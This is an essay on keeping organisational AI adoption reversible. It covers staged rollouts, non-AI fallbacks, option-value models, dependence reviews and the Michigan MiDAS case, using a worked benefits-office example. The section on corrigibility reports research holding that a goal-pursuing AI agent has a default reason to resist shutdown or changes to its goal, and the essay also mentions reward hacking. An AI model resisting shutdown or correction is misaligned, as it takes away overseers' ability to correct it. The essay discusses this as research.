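# Keeping the adoption of AI reversible: staged rollouts, non-AI fallbacks, portability, expiry dates and limits on dependence

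## Why errors that surface slowly call for reversible deployment

Reversible deployment means adopting an AI system in a way that lets the organisation later stop or replace it, and keep the service running, without intolerable expense or disruption. The opposite is lock-in, where stopping or replacing a system would be so expensive or disruptive that the organisation keeps it even when it knows the system does harm. Reversibility is a particular concern with AI because a system learns what to do from examples, ratings and written instructions, and what it learns can differ slightly from what the people it serves would want. That difference can persist for years before anyone sees the damage.

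Suppose a benefits office receives 40,000 claims a year, which 50 caseworkers used to decide. When a form made no sense, the caseworker telephoned the claimant. The office then bought an AI system that decides claims from the forms alone. On nine claims in ten, it decides as a caseworker would. The rest come from people who describe their circumstances badly, such as a man who writes that he is "managing" when he cannot climb his own stairs. The system refuses 3 per cent of these claims when a telephone call would have led to approval. That makes 120 wrong refusals a year, and it raises the office's overall refusal rate from 30 per cent to 30.3 per cent.

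### Value errors

The office has a value error, a gap between what an AI system in effect pursues and what the people it serves would want on reflection. The software has no bug in the usual sense, but it pays people whose forms show that they qualify, while the public wants it to pay people who actually qualify. This is also a slow-surfacing error, because the harm becomes visible only months or years after deployment.

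Writing down the right goal in advance is hard. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares it to drafting a contract. Economists treat complete contracts as routinely impossible, partly because some contingencies are unobservable or too expensive for an enforcer to verify. The office cannot tell from a form whether the man who wrote "managing" really is. Learning the goal from past behaviour is also hard. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone does not reveal the preferences of people who reason imperfectly. Ten years of caseworkers' decisions reflect their tiredness and monthly targets as well as their judgement, and the office cannot separate these influences using the files alone.

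A small gap matters more the harder the system optimises. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two switches, which have four possible settings between them. People score three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and score the fourth 0 because it makes two trains collide. A learned value function can match the first three scores exactly and still give the collision 1.0, and a strong enough optimiser will then pick the collision. Cross and colleagues prove that, in a finite world where people regard no state as perfect, only an exact match rules out such functions. However, the proof concerns the limit of unlimited optimising power, and a system that sorts forms is far from that limit.

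*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also ties catastrophe to extraordinary competence. It adds that most recorded cases of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend, are benign, and that designers can typically fix the objective. The benefits office resembles these cases more than it resembles the train crash. Its error is modest and repairable, but someone has to notice it, and the office must still be able to act on what they find.

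### What tests before release miss

Real language models respond to how people write. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested five areas, including government benefits, and found that markers of identity in a user's writing bias the answers. The study closest to the benefits office example is *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), which examines models that decide remedies from complainants' own words. Complaints written in the style of an older, college-educated or higher-status person reliably received slightly more generous remedies. Rewording the same complaint also often changed the sum awarded, and little of that variation was related to the group whose style was imitated. An auditor who compared only group averages would therefore miss most of the variation.

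Medical triage gives a more worrying example. One patient in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reported a week of difficult, painful swallowing. After the researchers rewrote the message in an uncertain tone, four of the five models stopped recommending a visit, while the majority view among physicians did not change. A similar rewrite of a message about stomach pain moved all five models towards recommending more resources. These are single cases chosen as illustrations, so they show that wording can change a model's recommendation, but not how often it does.

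The benefits office might not have caught its error before launch even if it had tested the system on 1,000 past claims. About a hundred of those would come from people who describe themselves badly, and the system would wrongly refuse about three of them. In roughly one such test out of five, chance alone would reduce that number to one or none. Even three disagreements in a thousand would look like ordinary variation between caseworkers. A larger sample would reduce the role of chance, but it would still miss changes that happen after release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists such changes: the incoming data shift, people alter their behaviour in response to the system's outputs, and new uses appear. For example, charities might learn which phrases succeed and teach them to their clients, which would leave claimants without an adviser further behind than any test on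 past claims could show.

The harm also stays hidden after launch, for reasons that Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, set out:

- Salience. No single refusal at the office looks scandalous, and each one comes with a plausible reason.
- Attribution. A family falls behind on rent after a refusal, but its rent also went up that spring.
- Measurement. Somebody has to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline, and an average can conceal the group that suffers.

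The benefits office faces a further difficulty, since people who write poor claims tend to write poor appeals. The detection lag, which is the time from the start of a harm to its recognition by someone able to act, could easily run to years here. Li and colleagues argue from an analogy with social media and do not measure how common such harms are, but they are still right that a sample of acceptable outputs does not establish that a system is safe in sustained use. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) makes much the same point about one-shot tests of chatbots, which pick up what a user likes now and largely miss later regret or growing reliance.

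### Why a system that accepts correction is not enough

AI safety researchers have mostly approached correction by studying how to build AI systems that accept it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues, under which an AI system is corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". The worry is that an agent pursuing a goal has a reason, by default, to resist being shut down or having its goal changed, because it would usually achieve less of the original goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that, beyond obeying a shutdown button, the original proposal said a corrigible agent should tend to repair safety measures that break and should preserve its programmers' ability to correct it as it evolves. Researchers have no complete method for building such agents.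 One candidate is to make an agent uncertain about its own reward, but ARCHES cites a 2017 result by Carey that this can fail when designers specify the uncertainty badly.

Suppose, however, that the benefits system is perfectly corrigible. Four years after launch, an analyst proves the error, the director orders a stop, and the system stops at once. Only eight of the 50 caseworkers remain, and they can decide 6,400 claims a year if they work on nothing else. That leaves 33,600 people waiting for money that many of them need this month, so the director turns the system back on.

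In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) draws the same distinction using two hypothetical hospitals. In one, an oversight committee can order the system suspended, but the hospital has no safe way to carry on without it. In the other, switching would be technically easy, but no responsible body has to consider the evidence. Tran uses "authoritative corrigibility" for an institution's capacity to take a substantiated challenge through to a decision that changes practice, and treats whether a workable alternative still exists as a separate condition. The review is conceptual and does not estimate how many real hospitals are in either position.

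The non-AI alternative tends to decay while the AI system runs. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) presents a model in which adopting AI takes no effort, but going back requires people to rebuild the skills they lost by using it, which gets harder the longer they use it. Experts therefore adopt AI as soon as AI-assisted work earns more than their own, while a population that relies on AI returns to unaided work only if those who stop using it relearn enough skill before they switch back to it. The model can't be used to estimate how fast caseworkers forget benefits law, but it shows that easy adoption is especially risky when errors surface slowly, because going back gets harder while the errors stay hidden. The gradual disempowerment argument extends this worry from one office to a whole society.

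### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general form of this problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the motor car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, anyone could have altered the car's design in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the smog.

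*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies Collingridge's dilemma to AI, notes that he did not consider it insurmountable. Since he distrusted prediction, he advised decision-makers to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which he called "corrigible" well before AI researchers adopted the word. A decision is highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only minor damage that they can quickly undo. When an error surfaces slowly, the decision fails the first condition, so it becomes more important that people can correct the error quickly and cheaply once they find it.

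Croy reasonably objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much of it they need early on, when Collingridge wants them to pay for it. A director might pay twenty caseworkers to guard against an error that nobody has identified and that may turn out to be rare or trivial. Still, the benefits office knows more than a car maker did in 1908. It can guess that badly written claims will cause trouble, and it can work out what twenty salaries cost. Croy reaches a similar position, that prediction comes in degrees and at least some of the options under development should be corrigible. How much to spend then depends on option value, which is what it is worth today to be able to choose differently after learning more.

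### A ceiling on risk and a floor under service

"Can we turn it off?" is the wrong test for the benefits office, which can turn its system off any afternoon. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, offer a better one. Informally, a system remains reversible while some authorised intervention can make a specified bad effect rare without giving up the service that people require. In symbols, an intervention *J* passes at a given moment if it meets two conditions:

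$$R(J) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad S(J) \ge u$$

Here *R*(*J*) is the risk that remains under the intervention: the worst-case probability of the bad effect over a fixed period, allowing for how the system may adapt. *S*(*J*) is the useful service that continues. The ceiling on risk is ε, and the service floor *u* is the least amount and quality of service that must continue. An intervention counts only if the supervisor has the authority and resources to carry it out. If none meets both conditions, the system fails. Han and Boyle wrote this for groups of AI agents that work together, so applying it to an office with staff and contracts stretches their idea, though the inequalities are compatible with that use.

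Suppose the office sets its ceiling at one wrong refusal per hundred badly described claims, and its floor at 90 per cent of all claims decided on time. In year five, with eight caseworkers left, its choices look like this:

| Intervention | Wrong refusals per 100 badly described claims | Claims decided on time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the system and warn staff about the error | 3 | 100% | Breaks the ceiling |
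| Switch the system off | 0 | 0% | Falls through the floor |
| Switch it off and give every claim to the caseworkers | 0 | 16% | Falls through the floor |
| Send badly described claims to the caseworkers, using a screen that finds 80% of them | 0.6 | 100% | Passes |

An off switch alone fails the test for any service floor above zero. The option in the last row passes only because eight people remain. With three, the office could reach at most 2,400 of the 4,000 difficult claims, and 1.2 wrong refusals per hundred would go uncaught. Staffing could fall that far without any change to the off switch, which is why Han and Boyle require the test to hold at every step of a system's growth.

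The paper gives an example of a control that still operates but no longer works. A supervisor tries to close a region to deliveries by withholding routes, but the agents have stored old routes and keep sending vehicles in. The paper also distinguishes an intervention that works from one that the available records can show to work, and an inspector needs the second kind.

The test is awkward for value errors because somebody has to name the bad effect beforehand, and the worst errors that surface slowly are the ones nobody thought to name. A sensible office would therefore run the test on several plausible errors and also on complete replacement of the system, since a full return to caseworkers removes any error in the software.

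### Stopping harm and undoing it

An office that passes the test can prevent new wrong refusals, but passing does not help the people the system has already refused. Han and Boyle state explicitly that reversal applies to the ability to produce an effect, and that physical consequences may persist.

If a system does harm at a steady rate *r*, the total harm by the time it stops is *r* × (*D* + *T*), where *D* is the detection lag and *T* is the time from recognition to an intervention that works. With 120 wrong refusals a year and a lag of four years, an office that can act within three months will have made 510 wrong refusals. An office that must first spend two years hiring and training will have made 720. Reversibility prevents the additional 210, but not the 480 that had already happened in both offices when the analyst proved the error. Either office can pay arrears to those people if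 it kept their original forms and can find them, but it cannot give back a lost tenancy.

Five practices bear on these quantities, and the office could have adopted all of them before launch:

- A staged rollout releases the system to successively larger groups, with a decision to continue, wait or withdraw between stages.
- Limits on dependence cap how much of the service, and of the skill behind it, the organisation hands over before it has a tested way back.
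- A non-AI fallback is a way of delivering the service without AI that is staffed, practised and ready to use, and *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) refuses to count one that exists only in documents.
- Portability is the ability to move data, instructions, records and workflows to another supplier or back in house.
- A sunset clause is a term in a law, contract or internal policy that ends the deployment on a set date unless somebody actively renews it.

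## Working out how much reversibility is worth

Economists first worked out option value for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to build on a wilderness that nobody can restore afterwards. In an invented example, building now brings a gain of 1 this decade and 6 later. Leaving the land alone brings nothing this decade, and the wilderness later turns out to be worth either 10 or nothing, with equal chances. On average, building now brings 7 and leaving the land alone brings 5.

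But a planner who waits ten years will know whether the wilderness is worth 10 or nothing, and can keep it in the first case and build in the second, which averages 8. If the planner learned nothing by waiting, waiting would be worth only 6, because the planner would build anyway, a decade late. The difference of 2 is the option value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, and it exceeds the 1 lost by waiting.

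The planner in this example does not dislike risk. Henry (1974) made the same point in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using a proposed ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Other economists applied the idea to business. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concluded that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when delaying costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observed that most investment spending is largely irreversible and can be delayed, so the rule applies widely. His 1994 textbook with Avinash Dixit, *Investment under Uncertainty*, became the standard treatment.

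In all these cases the decision-maker keeps the option open by waiting. An organisation considering an AI system can also adopt it now and pay to keep the decision reversible. Which is better depends largely on whether the organisation would learn anything by waiting.

### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch, sector by sector, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and if it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, and people learn this at the same rate however many sectors have switched.

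With the two technologies equally suited to every sector, a sector should switch when

$$Q_N - Q_O > m\,\lambda\,\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(D-1)\,Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right]$$

The left side is what the sector gains now by using the new technology, which produces *Q*<sub>N</sub>, instead of the old one, which produces *Q*<sub>O</sub>. The right side is the expected loss, where *m* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck with the new technology. The bracket gives the lasting loss from being stuck. This is the old technology's output plus damage of *D* times the new technology's output, minus the new technology's output, which the sector still receives. The old and new technologies grow at rates *g*<sub>O</sub> and *g*<sub>N</sub>, and people discount the future at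 rate ρ.

Adoption should therefore be gradual. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage switch first, and the rest follow as *m* falls and the new technology's advantage grows. In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start *m* at 20 per cent, assume that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average, and set η at one half. After ten years without a disaster, *m* falls to about 13 per cent, and after forty it falls to about 3 per cent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises it to 3.8 per cent.

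A better technology can spread more slowly, but only where the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. This happens because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, and because when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little of them. In sectors with smaller damages, faster growth speeds up adoption.

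The forty-year figure is not a forecast. The two technologies start out equally good, so delaying early on sacrifices almost no benefit, and the 20 per cent is double a survey estimate of existential risk from AI. Acemoglu and Lensman say these values are hugely uncertain.

If every sector can always switch back, η is zero, so the right side of the formula is also zero and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it is better. In the slower-growth example, lowering η from one half to one tenth brings full adoption forward from about 43 years to about 22. So even in this model, which is known for recommending delay, most of the case for delay comes from the difficulty of switching back.

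### Learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover harm only through use of the technology, and that more use makes discovery more likely. He calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning", since it allows people to discover the harm without anyone using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they accept that early adoption might help people learn.

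Gans's assumption fits value errors better. He argues that learning in the lab works well when the process being studied stays the same outside it, as is roughly true of drugs, and works badly when people change their behaviour in response. The benefits office has this problem because charities may start coaching their clients.

His model has two periods. In each, an organisation chooses how much to use an AI system, from not at all to fully. Full use brings a benefit *b* per period. With probability *m* the system is harmful, and full use then also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. Damage in the first period may go unseen. If the system is harmful, the chance that the organisation finds out before the second period equals the share of the service it handed to the system in the first, so after full use it is certain to find out. The organisation values second-period results at a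 fraction δ of first-period ones.

Suppose *b* = 1, *d* = 5, δ = 0.9 and the chance of harm is 20 per cent. The expected damage then equals the expected benefit, so an organisation that could learn nothing would be indifferent about adopting. Suppose also that 100 offices are in this position and 20 of them have harmful systems.

If the offices can turn back, they should all adopt fully. In the first period the 80 harmless systems gain 1 each and the 20 harmful ones lose 4 each, so the total is zero. The 20 offices with harmful systems then stop, and the others gain another 80 in total. After discounting, that second gain is worth 72, or 0.72 for each of the 100 offices.

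If the offices cannot turn back, their best plan is to start at half use. The first period again comes to zero. By the end of it, ten of the 20 offices with harmful systems have discovered the harm, but they are stuck at half use and lose 2 each in the second period. The other ten see no harm, expand to full use and lose 4 each. The 80 harmless systems gain 80, so the second period comes to 20, or 0.18 per office after discounting. Reversibility is therefore worth 0.54 to each office, a little over half of what a harmless system brings in a whole period.

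The same calculation for other chances of harm gives the following, with rounded figures:

| Chance of harm | Best first-period use if reversible | Value of that plan | Best first-period use if irreversible | Value of that plan | Worth of reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 1.31 | 100% | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 15% | 100% | 1.02 | 73% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 100% | 0.72 | 50% | 0.18 | 0.54 |
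| 25% | 100% | 0.43 | None | 0 | 0.43 |
| 30% | 100% | 0.13 | None | 0 | 0.13 |
| 35% | None | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |

Full adoption is the right choice up to a 32 per cent chance of harm if the organisation can reverse it, but only up to 12 per cent if it cannot. Reversibility is worth most to an organisation that is close to undecided about adopting, because one that is confident in the system does not expect to need it, and one that is sufficiently worried will not adopt even if it can reverse the decision.

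Under lab learning, the undecided office would get nothing from reversibility. It could wait instead, which would give up no expected benefit and teach it just as much as using the system. The 0.54 depends entirely on the assumption that people have to use the system to find the harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, applies the same reasoning to proposals for a pause, which it treats as only as good as what people learn during the pause.

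A single office may be able to learn by waiting even when the world as a whole cannot, because it can watch its neighbours. But if every benefits office waits for the others, none learns anything. Gans points out that too little of this learning tends to happen, because whoever goes first bears any losses while everyone else gets the information.

### The algebra, and three corrections

Anyone who wants to put in their own numbers should not copy the formulas from Gans's January 2024 draft, because some of them are wrong. The reversible case is simple. Full adoption is worth

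$$b - md + \delta(1-m)b$$

which is positive when

$$m < \frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b}$$

The draft has *d* − δ*b* in the denominator. With the numbers above, that would put the limit at 46 per cent instead of 32, and an office that adopted AI when the chance of harm was 40 per cent would expect to lose 0.46.

When adoption is irreversible and the office expands after seeing no harm, a first-period level of use *x* is worth

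$$(x+\delta)(b-md) + \delta m(d-b)\,x(1-x)$$

The term *x*(1 − *x*) captures the dilemma. More use reveals more, but it also leaves the office stuck with more. The best level between none and full is

$$x = \frac{b - md + \delta m(d-b)}{2\delta m(d-b)}$$

The draft has *b*(1 − δ*m*) in place of the correct last term of the numerator, which gives 57 per cent instead of 50 per cent when the chance of harm is 20 per cent. This looks like a copying error, because the draft's limit for full irreversible adoption, *b* / ((1 + δ)*d* − δ*b*), agrees with the corrected formula.

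The draft's remaining error is to continue partial adoption up to a 27 per cent chance of harm, the highest chance at which a quiet first period would justify expanding. The expected losses outweigh the gains above 23 per cent, so an office that cannot turn back should give up partial adoption above that level.

None of this changes the main conclusion that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, and more so when adoption is reversible. Gans (2025) keeps that conclusion in the published version.

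### Why the reversible answer is all or nothing

In the model's reversible case, a pilot is never the best choice, because the chance of discovering harm is proportional to use, so a pilot in a tenth of the service reveals only a tenth as much as full adoption. Real pilots can reveal much more than their share of use.

Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance of harm, and a pilot covering a tenth of the service has an 80 per cent chance of revealing any harm. The pilot is then worth 0.47, compared with 0.43 for full adoption, because the office learns nearly as much while risking much less. If the office could not reverse it, the pilot's value would fall by only 0.07, because a small, informative trial already provides much of the benefit of reversibility.

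Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a policy of this kind in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A regulator either releases a system immediately or first runs a limited experiment and uses the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. In a newspaper commentary, Gans (2024) also calls for more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, which is a more cautious position than his model's.

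A pilot works poorly when the harm is slow to appear. If the pilot had a 20 per cent chance of revealing the harm before it ended, finding no harm would leave the chance of harm at 21 per cent. That is above the 20 per cent at which the system breaks even, so the office would have learned too little to go ahead.

### When harm is slow to show

In Gans's model, full use of a harmful system is certain to reveal the harm by the end of the first period. An error that surfaces slowly might not be apparent by then, so the model needs another number, *q*, the probability that full use of a harmful system reveals the harm in time for the decision. Partial use lowers this probability in proportion, as before. This extension is not in Gans's paper and has not been peer reviewed, but the algebra is short.

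At a 20 per cent chance of harm, the best reversible plan is worth 0.72*q* and the best irreversible plan is worth 0.18*q*. Reversibility is therefore worth 0.54*q*.

| Chance that harm shows in time (*q*) | Value if reversible | Value if irreversible | Worth of reversibility | Chance of harm after a quiet period of full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 11% |
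| 25% | 0.18 | 0.045 | 0.135 | 16% |
| 10% | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.054 | 18% |

The example of the 100 offices shows why. At a *q* of 25 per cent, only five of the 20 harmful systems are discovered, and those five offices stop using them. The other 15 could stop just as easily, but they do not know that their systems are harmful, so the harm continues.

Low values of *q* are plausible. If a harm has a 7 per cent chance each year of becoming apparent, its chance over four years is about 25 per cent. *q* also depends on somebody tracing the harm to the system and getting the director to listen.

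Slow errors are a reason to want a way back, but their slowness makes it worth less. The remedy is to improve detection as well, for example with comparison groups that go without the system. An office that can turn back gains 0.072 from every ten percentage points it adds to *q*, while an office that cannot gains 0.018. Better detection is therefore worth four times as much to the first office, and by the same logic a way back is worth more to an office that is looking for errors.

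The proportional rule is exact only at the break-even chance of harm. It is a good approximation for a more hopeful organisation, but for a more pessimistic one it fails when *q* is too low. At a 25 per cent chance of harm, adoption stops being worthwhile once *q* falls below about 53 per cent, and reversibility then has no value because the organisation would not adopt in the first place.

### Comparing the worth with the yearly cost

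The 0.54 is a fraction of one period's benefit, and the office pays for reversibility over that same period, so the length of the period cancels out. Each year, an undecided organisation should be willing to spend up to *q* times 54 per cent of the system's yearly benefit on being able to turn back.

Suppose the system saves the benefits office 40 caseworkers' salaries a year after the licence fee. If harm were certain to show in time (a *q* of 100 per cent), the office could justify keeping up to 21 caseworkers it would otherwise let go. At a *q* of 25 per cent, it could justify keeping five. Five people could take over the 4,000 badly described claims if the office discovered its error, but they could not replace the system. Keeping the twenty caseworkers in the earlier example would be justified only if *q* were above 93 per cent.

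These calculations assume quite serious harm. Harm five times the benefit would equal 200 salaries a year, or about 1.7 salaries for each of the 120 wrong refusals. That seems too much for a late payment, though perhaps not for an eviction. If the total harm were less than the benefit of 40 salaries a year, then in the model, the office would keep the system running even after finding the error, and the ability to stop it would be worth nothing. In practice, the office would look for a cheaper fix than stopping, such as sending the difficult claims to people.

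The figure should also be lower because the model leaves out the effort of turning back. A real office has to recruit, retrain and work through a backlog. If turning back uses up *k* periods' worth of benefit, reversibility is worth (0.54 − 0.18*k*)*q*. Losing half a period's benefit would therefore reduce the 0.54 to 0.45.

The office may also be able to reduce the harm itself by finding wrongly refused claimants and compensating them. If this cut the damage from 5 to 3, reversibility would be worth 0.36, with the chance of harm still at 20 per cent and *q* at 100 per cent. Gans finds the same relationship more generally under learning by use: the more a planner invests in reducing harm, the less it gains from adopting quickly to discover it.

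How much a fallback costs depends on staffing and practice, and so does whether five caseworkers on a payroll count as one, so neither can be settled with a formula.

### Delay and the people who need the service

A natural objection to caution is that delay withholds benefits from people who need them now. A claimant who would get a decision from an AI system in a day waits six weeks for a caseworker, and a better expected outcome in five years does not help them pay this month's rent.

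This is a strong objection to waiting, especially when nobody is using the wait to learn, and the theory of option value leaves some room for it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but that it fails when people are very reluctant to accept less now in exchange for more later (a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution). People who live on benefits have good reason to be reluctant to make that trade.

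The objection is much weaker against reversibility, which usually lets an organisation adopt sooner. At a 25 per cent chance of harm, an office should adopt fully if it has a good way back and not at all if it has none. In Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, too, a lower chance of getting stuck brings adoption forward. But the office still has to pay for the reserve with money it could have spent on deciding claims faster.

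Fast adoption also puts a burden on particular people. When Gans's planner adopts at a 25 per cent chance of harm, the planner accepts an expected loss of 0.25 in the first period for the sake of a gain in the second, and the model adds the two together. However, the claimants wrongly refused in the first period may not be the ones who benefit later, and nobody asked them whether they would accept that risk so that the office could learn if the system was harmful. An organisation that relies on learning by use owes them at least a serious effort to find them and put things right.

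### Guessing the probabilities

Every number in these models is a guess, and a director could choose guesses to justify almost any budget. Some of them matter far less than others, though. For an organisation at its break-even chance of harm, where *m* = *b*/*d*, the worth of reversibility simplifies to

$$0.675\,q\,b\left(1-\frac{b}{d}\right)$$

If the damage is twice the benefit, this comes to 0.34*q* periods of benefit. If the damage is ten times the benefit, it comes to 0.61*q*, and it never exceeds 0.675*q*, however large the damage. So a director who cannot tell whether the system is worth adopting doesn't need a precise estimate of the damage. The result depends almost entirely on *q*, and an estimate of *q* could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

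It helps if the director starts from a proposed budget and works out what *q* would have to be to justify it, rather than estimating *q* and deriving a budget. Keeping five caseworkers costs an eighth of the yearly benefit, so with damage at five times the benefit, it pays for itself if *q* is above 23 per cent. The director can then ask the people who monitor the system whether they would have a one in four chance of noticing an error like this within four years, and how they would notice it. The answer depends on procedures and staff, and an inspector can check it.

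The break-even assumption matters here. A director who is confident that the system is safe will put *m* much lower, and at a 5 per cent chance of harm, reversibility is worth only 0.18*q*. But an error that is slow to surface also makes directors confident, because the system looks fine for a long time.

### What quiet years prove

Both papers treat the absence of bad news as evidence of safety, which is more justified in their models than it would be in a benefits office. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster is visible as soon as it arrives and does no damage before then, so a year with no visible disaster is harmless. In Gans's model, damage can go unseen, which is closer to a value error, but a period of full use without bad news still proves that the system is safe.

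If *q* is 25 per cent, a quiet period of full use lowers the chance of harm only from 20 per cent to 16 per cent. If the harm cannot show before the fifth year, because it takes that long for refused claimants to lose their homes and appear in another agency's statistics, four quiet years do not lower that chance at all.

This matters most when someone proposes to save money by cutting the reserve, for example after four years without complaints in which the five caseworkers have never had to take over. The reserve is worth slightly more by then than it was at launch. With the chance of harm at 16 per cent and the system in full use, the ability to turn back over the next period is worth 0.142, compared with 0.135 at launch. The value has risen because an office without a way back could have protected itself at launch by adopting only half the system, and now it has adopted all of it.

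If any harm were bound to show quickly, four years without complaints would be enough to justify cutting the reserve. Before cutting it, the director should therefore ask how likely the office was to have noticed any harm by now, which can't be judged from the lack of complaints.

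## Finding what a deployment makes hard to undo, and limiting it

How hard it is to reverse an AI deployment depends on what the organisation has given up by then, much of which it can predict before launch. A dependence review is a written estimate of what an AI system will replace or lock in, and of the time and money the organisation would need to return to the service floor without it. The results may justify limits on how much the system takes over.

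### Carrying out a dependence review

The reviewer first needs a target, because "we could go back" means little without a level of service to go back to. The benefits office wants to decide 90 per cent of its 40,000 yearly claims on time, which takes 45 caseworkers. Suppose it plans to cut its caseworkers from 50 to eight. The reviewer works through six kinds of dependence and might produce estimates like these, which are invented and give costs in caseworkers' yearly salaries:

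| Kind of dependence | What changes at the office | Time to get back | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 42 posts go, and the office would have to refill 37 | 6 months to recruit | 1 |
| Practical skill | Most people who can interview claimants leave | 18 months to train recruits | 18.5 |
| Readable records | The system stores scores instead of written reasons | 3 months to reconstruct open cases | 2 |
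| Connected systems | The system's decisions start payments automatically | 4 months to build manual entry | 2 |
| Legal duties | New rules require a decision within a week | 3 months to change the deadline | 0.5 |
| Users' attachment | Claimants plan around an answer within a day | 2 months to warn them and their advisers | 1 |

Reversing the deployment would cost 25 salaries in total, which the office can afford because the system saves it 40 salaries a year. Time is the bigger problem, because the reversal would take two years. Most of the work can happen in parallel, but training cannot start until recruits arrive. If the system keeps running during those two years, it will wrongly refuse another 240 people.

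Training takes 18 months because each experienced caseworker can train only one recruit at a time. Each recruit trains for six months and can then train someone else, so eight caseworkers become 16 after six months, 32 after 12 months and 45 after 18 months.

The last row would be very different for a system that keeps people company. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites a study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. Withdrawing a companion system could itself cause harm.

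Full replacement is the worst case, so the reviewer should also estimate what partial reversals would take. For example, the office could send its 4,000 badly described claims to the eight remaining caseworkers almost immediately.

The review should also name the person who can order a stop, their deputy, and the evidence that would require them to decide by a set date. The office should repeat the review at least yearly, and whenever it cuts staff, connects another system or gives the AI a new task. Each repeat should compare the office with its position before launch, because gradual changes look small when compared only with the previous year.

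### Evidence that a way back exists

Estimates like these are easy to make up, and the people who make them often want the project to go ahead. Tran offers some help in judging them, using "retained option value" to mean the practical scope an institution keeps for changing course after it has committed resources. This covers modifying the system, switching suppliers, returning to a simpler process, or ending the application while the service continues. Retained option value is a qualitative judgement, unlike option value in economics.

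Whether something counts as an alternative depends on the particular decision, the acceptable level of service, the resources available and the time limit. Tran regards a tested migration, a funded continuity plan and retained expertise as evidence that an alternative exists. A list of other vendors or a contractual right to terminate is weaker evidence. For the benefits office, a reviewer should give more weight to one week in which caseworkers decided a batch of claims without AI than to a signed statement that they could.

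Tran's two hypothetical hospitals need different remedies. One has a committee that may suspend its system but has no safe substitute. Giving the committee more power would achieve nothing, because suspending the system would put patients at risk, and the hospital would do better to spend the money on a substitute. The other hospital could easily switch, but it needs a decision procedure that requires someone to consider the evidence. A dependence review has to check for both problems.

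### How long Michigan took to correct MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had a problem much like that of the hospital with no decision procedure. It began developing the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2011 and started using it in October 2013. MiDAS was simpler than most systems now called AI. According to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), it used logic trees that could produce a finding of fraud from an unreturned questionnaire or certain multiple-choice answers. The state laid off many of the agency's staff and used the software in their place.

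MiDAS is best known for an error rate of 93 per cent, which Dale (2023), then director of the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, repeated in an official letter. According to the Associated Press (2017), the figure came from a review of cases that the computer had decided, so it does not apply to all of the roughly 40,000 people involved. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) separates more than 20,000 automatic decisions from about 28,000 in which staff were involved to some degree. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases involving staff and reversed 47.5 per cent of them.

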